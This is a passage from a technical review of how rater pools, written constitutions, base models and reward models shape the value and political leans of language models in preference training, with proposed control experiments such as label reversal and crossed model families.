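A model can match its group better simply by moving towards answers that are popular with everyone. To rule this out, Zhao and colleagues looked at questions kept out of training on which two groups' most common answers differed. They counted how often a model picked its own group's answer, and how often a model trained on the other group picked that same answer. A general move towards popular answers would raise both figures, while learning the group's views would raise only the first.

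| Method | Model trained on that group | Model trained on another group | Significant differences, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.1% | 29.1% | 0 |
| One-line description of the user | 30.2% | 28.2% | 4 |
| SFT | 37.7% | 30.3% | 12 |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% | 16 |

The last column counts combinations of a base model and a social division. With DPO, the first figure rose by more than 11 points and the second figure fell slightly, so the models had learned something specific to their groups. With SFT, the second figure rose slightly, which suggests that a small part of the gain was general.

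The effect was largest for politics, where the difference between the two figures was 26.8 points with DPO and 14.6 with SFT. The group whose answers the researchers used determined which way a model moved, and the training method affected how far. This suggests that both inputs and algorithm matter, although SFT used only the chosen replies and a different learning rate. The one-line description produced a difference of only 6.2 points, which is a reason to be cautious about simulating raters with a short label. However, the line described the user and did not ask the model to answer as a member of the group, so it did not test simulated raters directly.

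With equal amounts of data for each party, DPO raised agreement with Democrats' most common answers from 40% to 53%, averaged over the four models, but raised agreement with Republicans' only from 35% to 42%. This could be prior retention, because the models started closer to the Democrats. The Republicans' answers may also have been harder to predict from one question to the next. In that case, liberal and conservative data would have different effects even if DPO had no bias toward liberal content.

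Two features of the data limit the comparison with mirrored labels. Taking each group's most common answer turns even a narrow plurality into a unanimous preference, so the experiment exaggerates how much the labels would change if real raters were swapped. When a question had more than two possible answers, the rejected reply did not always defend the other group's choice, so the two datasets were not exact reversals of each other.

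Zhao and colleagues trained each model only once per group and method, and they propose random partitions of the respondents as a control for future work. In the original experiment, they trained only on questions where the groups' most common answers differed. The same rule applied to random halves would select questions on which the halves differed by chance, often because two answers were nearly tied. The experimenter should instead keep all the questions from the original comparison, including those on which the halves agree.

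### Whether raters' traits pass through neutral content

Raters might pass on their opinions to the model even when they judge responses on unrelated topics. If this happened often, removing political topics from the preference data would not remove the raters' politics from the model.

One finding by Zhao and colleagues resembles such a transfer, but the models were probably applying opinions they had learned explicitly. The researchers showed the trained models 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. For each of the four base models, training on Democrats' answers led to warmer affirmation of the writer than training on Republicans' answers, by 0.26 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale. The posts almost never revealed the writer's politics, but many concerned work and family, which the survey questions also covered. For two posts with especially large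 gaps, the most similar training question was the same in both datasets, with opposite answers chosen.

A stricter test needs neutral training data. One small experiment used PRISM conversations in which participants had not been asked to discuss values or controversies. Researchers used DPO to train four copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, each on about 600 preference pairs from participants in one country (the United States, Britain, Chile or Mexico). They then compared each model's answers to international survey questions with those given by people in the four countries.

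There was no reliable sign that the models had absorbed their raters' national opinions. The American and British models matched their own countries slightly better than they matched the average of the other three, by about 0.02 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. The Chilean and Mexican models matched their own countries slightly worse than the others. All four differences were statistically indistinguishable from zero. Four identical models would also show this pattern, because every model was closer to American and British opinion (about 0.74) than to Chilean or Mexican opinion (0.70 to 0.72). Comparing different models on the same country's answers avoids this problem.

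The American and British models differed slightly in style. Of 22 features, three differed reliably. The American model used more colons and a slightly wider vocabulary, and the British model used more question marks. A classifier correctly identified the model from its style only 53% of the time. These small differences may not come from the raters' preferences, because PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so the two models also learned from different conversations.

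The result is only weak evidence against transfer in general, since 600 pairs and a model of this size may be too little to reveal it. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, found that small models picked up political bias from larger models' answers to school mathematics. The difference may be that a larger model supplying training answers determines every word of them, while a rater only chooses between existing responses. To test this with human raters, an experimenter could have people from two countries judge the same neutral pairs, train a model on each country's judgments, and compare the two models' answers to one country's survey questions. Models trained on random halves of each country's raters would serve as the control.

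## Reversing the written guidelines

Written guidelines are another input that an experimenter can change while keeping the same raters. They affect the model only through the labels that raters produce, so reversing a guideline relies on the raters to flip their labels. Raters may misread the new instruction, ignore it or refuse to follow it. Mirroring the labels avoids this problem because the experimenter flips every label directly in the dataset.

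The rater can also be a language model. In constitutional training, which Anthropic introduced in 2022 as Constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles called a constitution. According to *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, a 2025 review, a model reads two responses and an instruction such as "Choose the response that is less harmful", then picks one, and its picks replace human labels in training. The review calls AI feedback "low-noise, high-bias". An AI rater is convenient for a reversal experiment because few of its labels change by chance, but any bias it has will affect the labels consistently.

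The lean comes partly from the rater's pretraining. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that a model draws on its pretraining data when it judges whether a principle applies to a response. If the developer uses the same SFT model as both rater and starting point, that model's lean enters training twice, through the labels and the KL penalty. Using a separate rater avoids this duplication.

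Some developers use the constitution at more than one stage. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a model trained first on synthetic documents about the constitution's rules, then on example answers written by another model that had the constitution in its instructions. GRPO came next, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging each answer against the constitution. Reversing the constitution at every stage would change both the model that GRPO starts from and the rewards. To study the judge's effect alone, an experimenter would reverse only the judge's copy.

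### Four versions of one guideline

A good design has four arms: the original guideline, a reversed one, an unrelated one and none at all. Everything else stays the same, including the prompts, candidate responses, raters and algorithm.

The unrelated guideline shows whether a long set of rules changes the labels, whatever the rules are about. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) provides an example to follow. Its control document is a fictional handbook on careful work that imitates the structure and tone of Claude's constitution but contains no ethics. The handbook is an imperfect match because it is shorter, at about 21,000 tokens compared with about 34,000 for the constitution.

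Raters in the arm without a guideline still need a question to answer. "Which response is better?" is a reasonable choice, but "Which response is less harmful?" may already favour one side. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) argues that training for harmlessness moves models towards liberal American values, and gives the models' disapproval of corporal punishment as an example.

Before training a model, the experimenter should count how often the labels favor value X under each guideline. Suppose the rater chooses the response expressing X in 80% of pairs under the original guideline. A full reversal would reduce this to 20%, but under the reversed guideline the rater still chooses that response in 45% of pairs. The labels have shifted by 35 points instead of 60. The training algorithm cannot have caused the 25-point shortfall, because it was present in the labels before training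 began.

Without this count, an experimenter could easily attribute a bias in the labels to the algorithm. With a neutral reference model and β = 1, KL-penalised training at its optimum reproduces the proportions in the labels, so the two models express X in 80% and 45% of their answers. In log-odds these are 1.39 and -0.20, and half their sum is 0.59. An experimenter who assumed that the reversal had worked would mistake 0.59 for a push towards X by the algorithm.

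The arm without a guideline helps to explain the shortfall. If the rater chooses X 64% of the time with no guideline, the baseline log-odds are 0.58. The original guideline then raises them by 0.81 and the reversed one lowers them by 0.78, so the two are about equally effective and the shortfall reflects the rater's own lean towards X. If the rater instead chooses X 50% of the time with no guideline, the original guideline moves the log-odds by 1.39 and the reversed one by only 0.20, which means the rater resisted the reversed guideline in particular or found it unclear. In both cases, the shortfall comes from an input rather than from the training algorithm.

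As with two rater pools, the experimenter has to compare the labels pair by pair. If the share of labels favoring X falls from 80% to 45%, 35% of the labels could have flipped, all away from X, or 75% could have flipped, 55% away from X and 20% towards it. Having the rater judge some pairs twice under the same guideline shows how many labels flip by chance. Training another model on the original labels with every choice swapped would show the effect of full compliance with the reversed guideline.

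### Why negation is a poor reversal

Suppose a guideline to choose the more compassionate response favours opposition to the death penalty. Reversing it to "Choose the less compassionate response" would favour coldness more than support for the death penalty. An answer that supports the death penalty and expresses sympathy for victims' families could lose to a callous one that opposes it.

Negated guidelines can also favor harmful answers, which an AI rater may refuse to choose. If the experimenter drops the refused pairs from one arm only, the arms no longer contain the same pairs. It is safer to train every arm on only the pairs that have a label in all arms, and to report how many pairs were removed because of refusals. Human raters can quit if they object to a guideline, so the reversed arm can end up with a different group of raters.

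Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, measured how well AI raters follow rules that go against their usual judgement. They took human choices between chatbot answers, flipped every label, and had GPT-4o write rules that would explain the flipped choices. One rule was to select the response that "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic". AI raters then applied the rules to new pairs. This is how often their choices agreed with the flipped labels:

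| Rater | Without the rules | With the rules | Without the rules, choices swapped afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.9% | 66.4% | 72.3% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 35.9% | 39.5% | 66.7% |

GPT-4o mostly followed the reversed guidelines, but GPT-3.5-Turbo hardly changed its choices. For both models, swapping the choices afterwards worked better than reversing the guidelines. An experimenter who had trained a chatbot on GPT-3.5-Turbo's labels would have seen little effect from the reversal, whatever the algorithm. The raters differed less in a larger test with 324 new pairs, where GPT-4o reached 61.5% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 54.2%.

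Findeis and colleagues also suspect that a few such rules can give the rater an "opposite persona", which reverses its choices even where no rule applies. A guideline meant to reverse one value might then also make the chatbot rude or inaccurate.

Negating a guideline also changes its framing. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B apply 185 principles to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen a response. Positively framed principles, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", had 27% higher odds of matching the human choice than negatively framed ones, such as "Choose the response that is least unreliable". With that difference in odds, if a negatively framed principle matched 55% of choices, a positively framed one would match about 61%.

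The pattern was different after training. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model on labels based on 58 of Anthropic's principles, then used a separate copy of Llama-3-8B to judge whether the trained model's answers followed each principle better than the starting model's. Eight of the ten principles on which the trained model did best were negatively framed, while eight of the ten on which it did worst were positively framed.

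Framing may not be the reason, because the principles also differed in topic. Many of the negatively framed ones concerned caution and cultural sensitivity, while many of the positively framed ones concerned rights and the good of humanity. The lowest win rate, 23%, was for a negatively framed principle about ethical sensitivity. The average win rate across all 58 principles was 45.5%, so the trained model's answers followed them slightly less well than the starting model's did. An experimenter should therefore check both the labels and whether the trained model follows its guideline.

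### Swapping priorities

A better reversal changes which of two acceptable values takes priority. The original guideline might be "When mercy for the offender conflicts with justice for the victim, choose the response that gives more weight to mercy." The reversed version ends with "justice" instead of "mercy". Both versions are positively framed and almost the same length, and a rater can follow either without choosing a harmful answer.

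Only pairs in which the two values conflict should flip, so the dataset needs many such pairs. *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) generated more than 300,000 user queries that force a trade-off between values in model specifications, the documents that set out how developers want their models to behave. It also found thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in these documents, so changing one sentence in a real specification may have little effect if other passages still favour the original priority.

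The descriptions of the two values can also make one look better than the other. *VISA* (2026) uses a prompt that describes survival and self-expression values, then asks which of two responses shows more self-expression. Asking which shows more survival values would reverse the task without negation. But the prompt associates survival values with "low levels of trust and tolerance", which could make a rater reluctant to choose the response that shows them.

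An experimenter can test whether raters follow the guidelines before collecting the labels. *RewardAnything* (2025) includes a benchmark of how well reward models adapt their judgements to a written principle. An experimenter can also train raters to follow the guidelines. *SALMON* (2023) randomly negates some of the principles in a reward model's training data so that the model learns to follow the text it receives.

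### Applying one group's rules to another group's choices

Findeis and colleagues also tested whether rules drawn from one group's choices would fit another's. Their method reverses constitutional training. They give a language model pairs of responses and people's choices between them, and the model generates rules that could explain each choice. The researchers then merge similar rules, test how well each one reproduces the choices, and keep the best.

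They applied this to two groups in PRISM who were born in different regions. Group A's data consisted of 30 pairs in which its members had preferred an answer from the model Mistral-7b. Group B's consisted of 80 pairs in which its members had rejected an answer from Llama-2-7b. GPT-4o then judged both sets of pairs using each group's rules, and matched the human choices this often:

| Rules given to GPT-4o | Group A's choices | Group B's choices |
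|---|---|---|
| Group A's rules | 77.2% | 37.9% |
| None | 58.3% | 57.1% |
| Group B's rules | 50.0% | 61.5% |

Group A's rules predicted Group B's choices worse than chance, but Group B's rules predicted Group A's choices no better or worse than chance. This may be because Group A's rules strongly favoured concise answers, while Group B's were more varied, though they often favoured detail. GPT-4o was also instructed to choose at random when no rule applied, so a result of 50% could mean that Group B's rules often didn't apply to Group A's pairs.

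The researchers did not train a chatbot on these labels, so a training algorithm cannot have caused the asymmetry. An experimenter who trained on the labels without counting them first might have blamed the algorithm. The exact figures are uncertain. With only 30 pairs, chance could easily move a result by ten percentage points, and the researchers tested each group's rules on the same pairs that had produced them. Every preferred answer in Group A's data came from Mistral-7b, so a rule based only on that model's style would also have scored well.

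As a manipulation check, an experimenter could use the method to extract rules from the labels in each arm and see whether the priority had changed. The method may miss small changes, since the improved version in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) still had difficulty with datasets in which the responses differed subtly. Findeis and colleagues also caution that several sets of rules can fit the same choices, so a good fit does not prove that raters used those rules.

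### A public constitution and a company's constitution

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared two constitutions by training a model on each. One was Anthropic's own. For the other, 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals. The researchers kept enough of the most widely supported proposals to give both constitutions 95 distinct ideas, and rewrote them as instructions for an AI rater. About half the ideas appeared in both.

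The two training runs used the same pretraining data, human labels for helpfulness, prompts, settings, number of steps and random seed. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability, age and gender. Since only the constitution differed, this is evidence that a written guideline can change a model's behaviour under a fixed algorithm. But the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so the comparison does not show how much the results would vary with a different seed.

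The models did not differ measurably in which American political groups their answers resembled most. This leaves open whether guidelines can change a political tilt, because the selection method removed divisive proposals. The researchers divided the participants into two groups by their votes, then scored each proposal by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other agreed, the score was 0.38, well below the cut-off of 0.723. A constitution made this way is unlikely to contain the principles on which political groups disagree most.

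The public constitution moved the model's answers 2 to 3 percentage points further from the opinions of every political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give opinions, perhaps due to the constitution's principles on impartiality. A measure that ignored refusals could have missed this effect.

The study did not include a reversed, unrelated or empty constitution. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained some models on a guideline and others on its reversal, then compared the models' values.

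Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, came closest to reversing the written guidelines. Between pretraining and alignment, they trained models on synthetic documents about a specification. In one experiment, one specification explained a preference for certain cheeses by their affordability, and another by pro-American values. They trained one model for each specification, then gave both the same fine-tuning on cheese preferences. Each model generalised towards the value in its own specification.

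The written specification therefore changed what the models learned, even though the data and algorithm were the same. However, the models learned directly from the documents, with no rater applying them, and affordability and pro-American values are not opposites. A reversal experiment could use one guideline that puts affordability ahead of American origin and another that does the opposite. A rater would apply both to the same pairs, such as a recommendation for a cheap imported cheese and one for an expensive American cheese. The experimenter would then count how many labels flipped before training a model on each set of labels.

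## Separating the base model's values from the effect of training

Suppose an experimenter trains a model twice, the second time with the labels reversed, and both versions end up supporting the death penalty. The labels cannot explain a lean that survives their reversal, but the lean may well have been there before training began, so the result does not show that the algorithm caused it. Under a KL penalty or DPO, training that reaches the optimum keeps all of the starting model's lean, whichever side the labels favour.

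Subtracting the starting model's value bias removes only part of the base model's influence, because the base model can affect the experiment in up to three ways. Training starts from it to produce the policy, the model being trained. Developers also build most reward models from a pretrained language model, by replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a score. And a model from the same family often writes the candidate responses.

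### Leans that the subtraction misses

Suppose the policy starts out neutral and 60% of the labels favour support for the death penalty. A reward model with no lean would score supportive answers 0.41 points higher than opposing ones, or 0.41 points lower after the labels are swapped. But this reward model inherited a lean from its base model that adds 0.10 to supportive answers in both cases, so the differences are 0.51 and -0.31. At β = 0.1, the two trained models end up with log-odds of 5.1 and -3.1, and half their sum is 1.0. The policy's starting lean was zero, so it explains none of this 1.0, and the experimenter could easily mistake it for a content tilt.

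An advantage of 0.10 is hard to notice in a reward model, because it corresponds to choosing the supportive answer 52.5% of the time. Changing β makes it easier to find, because halving β doubles a lean that comes from the scores but does not change one that the policy keeps from its starting point. Fitting the reward model should remove an inherited lean on questions that the preference pairs cover well, so the lean is more likely to remain on questions they rarely cover.

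Candidate responses can introduce a bias of their own. Developers sometimes take every chosen response from one model and every rejected response from another, as in part of Olmo 3's preference data. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) shows that a single feature of the responses then predicts the label with accuracy 1/2 + |p - q|/2, where p and q are the shares of the two models' responses that have the feature. If the first model supports the death penalty in 60% of its responses and the second in 40%, support predicts the label 60% of the time, even though nobody chose a response for that reason.

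An average over the whole dataset can hide a political difference between the two models that write the responses. Suppose the first model takes the left-leaning side in 70% of its responses on one topic and 30% on another, while the second model does the opposite. Both models lean left half the time overall, but within each topic the political side predicts the label 70% of the time. Swapping the labels reverses the lean on each topic, so an experimenter would attribute it to the preferences in the labels when it came from the choice of models. Having one model write both responses avoids this.

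### Measuring the lean before training

The first precaution is to measure the base model and the SFT model before preference training, and the reward model before using it. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) tested several checkpoints of Olmo 3 on 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, putting each statement to the model 2,160 times with varied wording. The base model already leaned the same way as the later checkpoints, and only the strength of the lean differed. A researcher who tested only the finished chatbot could have attributed the lean to DPO when it was already there.

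Despite this result, the inputs to alignment may still contribute to the bias. In Olmo 3's pretraining data, Ceron and colleagues found 1.7 to 1.8 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio was 6.3 in the SFT data and 4.5 in the DPO data. The model's stances on eight policy issues also correlated strongly with the stances in its training data (0.91 to 0.96). But the datasets lean in the same direction on every issue, so we cannot tell from the correlation which dataset produced the model's stances.

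Base models are difficult to test with questions because they are trained to continue text rather than answer questions. Pythia-12B, another model in the study, gave so many invalid answers that its correlation with its training data (0.66) was not statistically significant. An experimenter can avoid this problem by measuring the probability that the base model assigns to each possible answer.

### What reward models inherit

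Measuring one base model can show its value bias, but not whether that bias survives training. Training models from different families on the same data can show whether it does. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) began with ten leading public reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma 2. They gave each model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score many one-word answers.

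They then compared how the reward models ranked words from a dictionary that psychologists use to study values. The dictionary covers agency, meaning the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, meaning relationships with others (love, family, friendship). They used 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best.

Reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher, and communion words lower, than reward models based on Gemma did. Both differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, which suggests that the scores reflected values and not just familiarity with certain words. The effects were medium-sized, at about two-fifths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

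The difference also appeared among the highest-scoring answers. For the Gemma-based models, an average of 5 of the top 10 answers concerned communion and none concerned agency. For the Llama-based models, the averages were 3.67 for communion and 2.33 for agency, so they also favoured communion, but less strongly.

A second dictionary, covering five moral concerns, gave less consistent results. When asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference in care clearly reversed when the models were asked for the worst thing. The differences in authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same direction, so they may partly reflect which words a model scores highly whatever the question.

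Public reward models differ in more than their base model, which weakens comparisons between them. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion, and their developers had used different data and methods. Christian and colleagues therefore looked for the same difference in the language models themselves, comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns from the first dictionary. Llama again favoured agency and Gemma communion, in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

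The researchers also calculated the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama under KL-penalised training. If Gemma gives a word probability p and Llama gives it q, the required reward is proportional to ln(q/p), plus a constant. This log ratio can be huge for words that neither model would use, so they multiplied it by the average of p and q. When the question was what the greatest thing ever is, "Freedom" scored highest and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so a size mismatch between the public reward models probably didn't cause the difference.

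### How much preference data it takes to remove the difference

Christian and colleagues next trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, with identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two models' word scores was widest at the start. It narrowed during roughly the first third of training, then stayed about the same and did not close. Scores for agency words such as "choice" rose in the Gemma-based model, and scores for communion words such as "families" rose in the Llama-based model.

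In further runs, the researchers used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second dataset. More data reduced the gap, and they estimate that mitigating it takes about 100,000 pairs or more. This number is specific to their experiment, because the pairs came from general preference datasets and only some of them would have involved a choice between agency and communion. Far fewer pairs might have the same effect if each had a wide value gap.

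Runs with more data also trained for longer. Each run went through its data twice in batches of 16, so the smallest run made about 1,600 updates and the largest about 13,000. The extra updates, rather than the extra pairs, could therefore have narrowed the gap. The run on 77,000 pairs is some evidence against this, because thousands of further updates on the same data did not close the gap. Training for the same number of updates on datasets of different sizes would settle the question.

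A third model family, Qwen, did not follow this pattern. A reward model based on Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based one, and its distance from the Llama-based model did not narrow during training but, if anything, grew. The Qwen-based model still differed from both others after more than 100,000 pairs. An experimenter who had tested only Llama and Gemma could have concluded that enough preference data always removes the base model's influence.

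Christian and colleagues also examined two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. A large gap remained between them. But these models were trained with a different objective, which keeps the part of the network that predicts the next token and penalises changes that would damage the network's ability to write. That penalty could easily preserve the base model's values too.

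The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the base model. The two reward models differ in the direction one would expect from their base models, but ordinary training on that much data might have removed the difference. Four runs on the same 630,000 pairs could separate the two explanations, with each base model trained once with the penalty and once without it. If the gap closed only without the penalty, this would indicate that the direction of the bias came from the base model and that the method preserved it.

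Christian and colleagues trained their reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so the difference in values between the Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models could have come partly from the tuning that Meta and Google had already done. Finding the same difference between the pretrained versions makes pretraining the more likely source, but does not show how much each stage contributed.

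### A lean from data without political preferences

Reward models can acquire a political lean even when their training data express no political preferences. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) first found a left-leaning bias in three public reward models trained on human preferences. They then trained their own reward models on pairs of true and false responses, with the true one marked as preferred. The pairs came from four sources, including science questions and facts from Wikipedia. They removed the examples about politics, which made up less than 1% of each of three sources and about 2% of the fourth.

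This is close to a placebo test, because the models went through ordinary reward-model training without the suspected cause of the bias, people's political preferences. Fulay and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on each of the four datasets, with five runs for each combination. They tested the trained models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. The left-leaning statements received the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations, and larger models usually leaned further left.

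If the combinations had been independent and equally likely to lean left or right, at least 11 of the 12 would have leaned left only 0.3% of the time. But they were not independent. They shared one model family and one set of test statements, so a single quirk of either could have affected all twelve.

Because facts determined the labels, biased raters and guidelines cannot explain the result. Removing the political examples makes explicit political content an unlikely cause too. Style is another possible cause. For example, if false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more negations, a reward model that learned to penalise "not" would lean left. A simple classifier trained only on sequences of up to three words had a political lean similar to that of the reward models on one dataset, which consisted of facts and falsehoods written by language models, but not on the other three.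 Style could still have had an effect through features that such short sequences do not capture.

The base model remains a plausible cause. Pythia may have learned during pretraining that left-leaning claims tend to appear in the same kinds of text as accurate ones. Ceron and colleagues found 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one in The Pile, Pythia's pretraining dataset, a higher ratio than in the other pretraining datasets they studied. Yet Pythia-12B showed only weak stances and leaned slightly towards restricting migration.

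The bias could also come from the test statements. GPT-3.5 wrote the statements for both sides, and if the left-leaning ones sound more like textbook facts, a reward model trained to recognise facts would score them higher. The training method could be biased too, but the results differed by topic. Left-leaning statements scored 0.23 points higher on labour unions, while right-leaning ones scored 0.15 points higher on the death penalty. A method that pushed every answer to the left would not produce this reversal.

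Two further controls would have narrowed down the cause of the lean. The first is to swap the labels, so that the model learns to score false statements above true ones. If the lean then moved to the right, the reward models would be treating left-leaning statements as more like true ones. If it stayed on the left, the cause would have to be the base model, the method or the test statements, not the labels. The second control is to repeat the training with another model family, which could show whether the lean was specific to Pythia.

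*Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) trained models to predict the political positions of individual candidates, and the models did best on left-wing candidates. In a related reversal test, the researchers flipped every position. Predictions improved for right-wing candidates and got worse for left-wing ones, but the reversed right-wing candidates were still harder to predict than the original left-wing ones. If the models' own politics had been the only reason for the difference, these two groups should have been about equally easy to predict. The base model's lean therefore seems to explain part of the difference. Some of the rest may come from the data, since the researchers suggest that left-wing positions may be easier to model.

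### Varying the base, the data and the method together

An experiment with several base models can also vary the dataset and training method. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, trained all eight combinations of two models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two methods (DPO and PPO). They measured how the models balanced honesty against kindness. In a typical test, a speaker thinks a friend's cake deserves one star out of five, and the model chooses what the speaker would say from options such as "terrible" and "not amazing".

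The researchers fitted a psychological model of polite speech to the answers. The model estimates how much weight a speaker gives to conveying the truth, making the listener feel good, and appearing both honest and kind. They repeated the estimates at intervals during preference training.

The weights the models placed on each value changed most in the first quarter of training. Training on UltraFeedback led both models to put more weight on conveying the truth, and less on the listener's feelings, than training on HH-RLHF did. But Qwen put more weight on conveying the truth than Llama did with either dataset and either method, and the two models did not converge during training. A researcher who had trained only Qwen could have attributed its frankness to UltraFeedback or DPO rather than to its base model.

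Murthy and colleagues found smaller differences between DPO and PPO, but their design could not test the methods thoroughly. They trained for only one pass through the data, and every model first went through SFT on the chosen responses. The PPO runs all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, whose developers had used parts of both datasets. Changing the dataset under PPO therefore changed the SFT examples and the prompts, but not the reward model.

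One apparent effect of PPO may come from this shared reward model. On a measure of how honest or kind the speaker wants to seem, where 1 is wholly honest and 0 wholly kind, all four PPO models ended near 0.7. With DPO, Qwen came close to 1 and Llama stayed lower. The PPO results could be similar because of PPO itself or because all four models were trained on the same scores. ArmoRM is also one of the Llama-based reward models that Christian and colleagues tested, so the PPO runs with Qwen used a policy and a reward model from different families, while those with Llama used the same family for both.

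In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky used a simpler design that also measured chance variation. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three random seeds for each combination. They then tested each model for 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. These biases are errors of reasoning, not values, but the same design would work for value bias.

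Models that shared a pretrained base had more similar biases than models that shared fine-tuning data. The silhouette score, which is 1 when groups are perfectly separate and about 0 when they overlap, was 0.104 for models grouped by base and 0.028 for models grouped by fine-tuning data. The base therefore mattered more, but both groupings overlapped heavily. The same pattern appeared in models that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral. The two original base models also differed in architecture, so pretraining data may not account for the whole effect.

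### Giving one model opposite leans

Model families differ in so many ways that an experimenter cannot tell which difference caused a result. A cleaner comparison starts from two copies of one model. The experimenter fine-tunes one copy to support the death penalty and the other to oppose it, using the same prompts and answers of similar length, and then gives both the same preference training. Liu and colleagues retrained partisan models in a similar way.

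Training each of the two copies on both the original and the mirrored labels gives four runs, which are enough to measure how much of a starting lean survives. If the installed leans are equal and opposite in log-odds, averaging the four results cancels the effects of the leans and the labels. Any remaining bias must come from another source, such as the algorithm, the candidate responses or the reward model.

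Christian and colleagues trained this kind of bias into a model for another purpose. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 360 examples in which the answer to questions about the best thing ever was one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" or "tradition". The model then answered nine new versions of the question with one of these words. They also compared its word probabilities with the original Gemma's across ten categories of moral words, and only the category containing the trained words had changed noticeably. The same check would help confirm that two copies with opposed values differ only in the intended value.

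An installed lean may be easier to remove than one from pretraining, because a few hundred examples can teach a model to give certain answers without changing the many associations behind them. So even if preference training erases an installed lean, a lean from pretraining might survive. The experimenter can make the test stricter by installing the lean with more varied examples and checking that it extends to topics the examples did not cover.

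### Crossing the policy with the reward model

To find out whether a value bias comes from the policy or the reward model, the experimenter has to vary their base models separately. With two model families, this means training a Llama policy and a Gemma policy, each once with a Llama-based reward model and once with a Gemma-based one. The bias comes from the policy's starting point if it changes with the policy's base model, and from the reward model's scores if it changes with the reward model's base.

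All the reward models should learn from the same preference pairs. *PoEM* (2026) describes a public set trained this way, the Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which are built on several sizes of Qwen3 and Llama. The paper trained a policy with each of several reward models, then tried to reproduce the policy trained with the largest one, a Llama model, by combining other policies. The best combination relied mostly on the policy trained with a 3-billion-parameter Llama reward model, and less on the one trained with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen reward model. This is consistent with reward models from one family sharing preferences, but the paper did not test for values.

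Pairing a policy with a reward model from another family can itself lower performance. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports PPO runs with 17 reward models and one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model came from a different starting point than the policy, even if the reward model had scored well in tests. This happened even with reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a pretrained base with Tulu. Families also tokenize text differently, which complicates PPO, so all 17 reward models used the policy's tokenizer.

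A mismatched pair might therefore show a smaller tilt because training worked less well. The experimenter can check this by measuring how far the labels moved each policy on a question where the two families have the same lean. If the mismatched policies moved less there too, poor training is the likely explanation.

Using copies of one model with opposite installed leans reduces the problem, since the policy and the reward model then share a tokenizer and nearly all their history. Another option is to leave the policy untrained, have it write 16 answers to each prompt, select the one each reward model scores highest, and compare the tilt of the selected answers. In *RewardBench 2*, reward models that did well in tests also tended to do well at this kind of selection, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 models, and the mismatch that hurt PPO did not have the same effect on selection. The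 two models do not need the same tokenizer, because the reward model can process the finished answers as ordinary text. However, selection can only reveal a preference among answers the policy already writes, and it does not show how far training would amplify that preference.

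## Checking that the measuring instrument does not create the tilt

Every experiment described so far depends on the choice of questions, scorer and zero point. The effects of a poor choice can look like effects of training, and changing the zero point alone can change the result. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) compared models' answers for different countries with those countries' real scores on six cultural dimensions. For every country, the models' answers fell near the middle of almost every scale. The researchers decided that measuring distance from the real score was not enough, so they adopted a measure that also accounts for the global average. The new measure can change a model's ranking even if its answers stay the same.

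### Where the zero point comes from

A political questionnaire usually reflects one country's disputes. Opposing the death penalty counts as left-leaning in the United States, but no member of the European Union has the death penalty, so the same answer would score near the centre on a European questionnaire.

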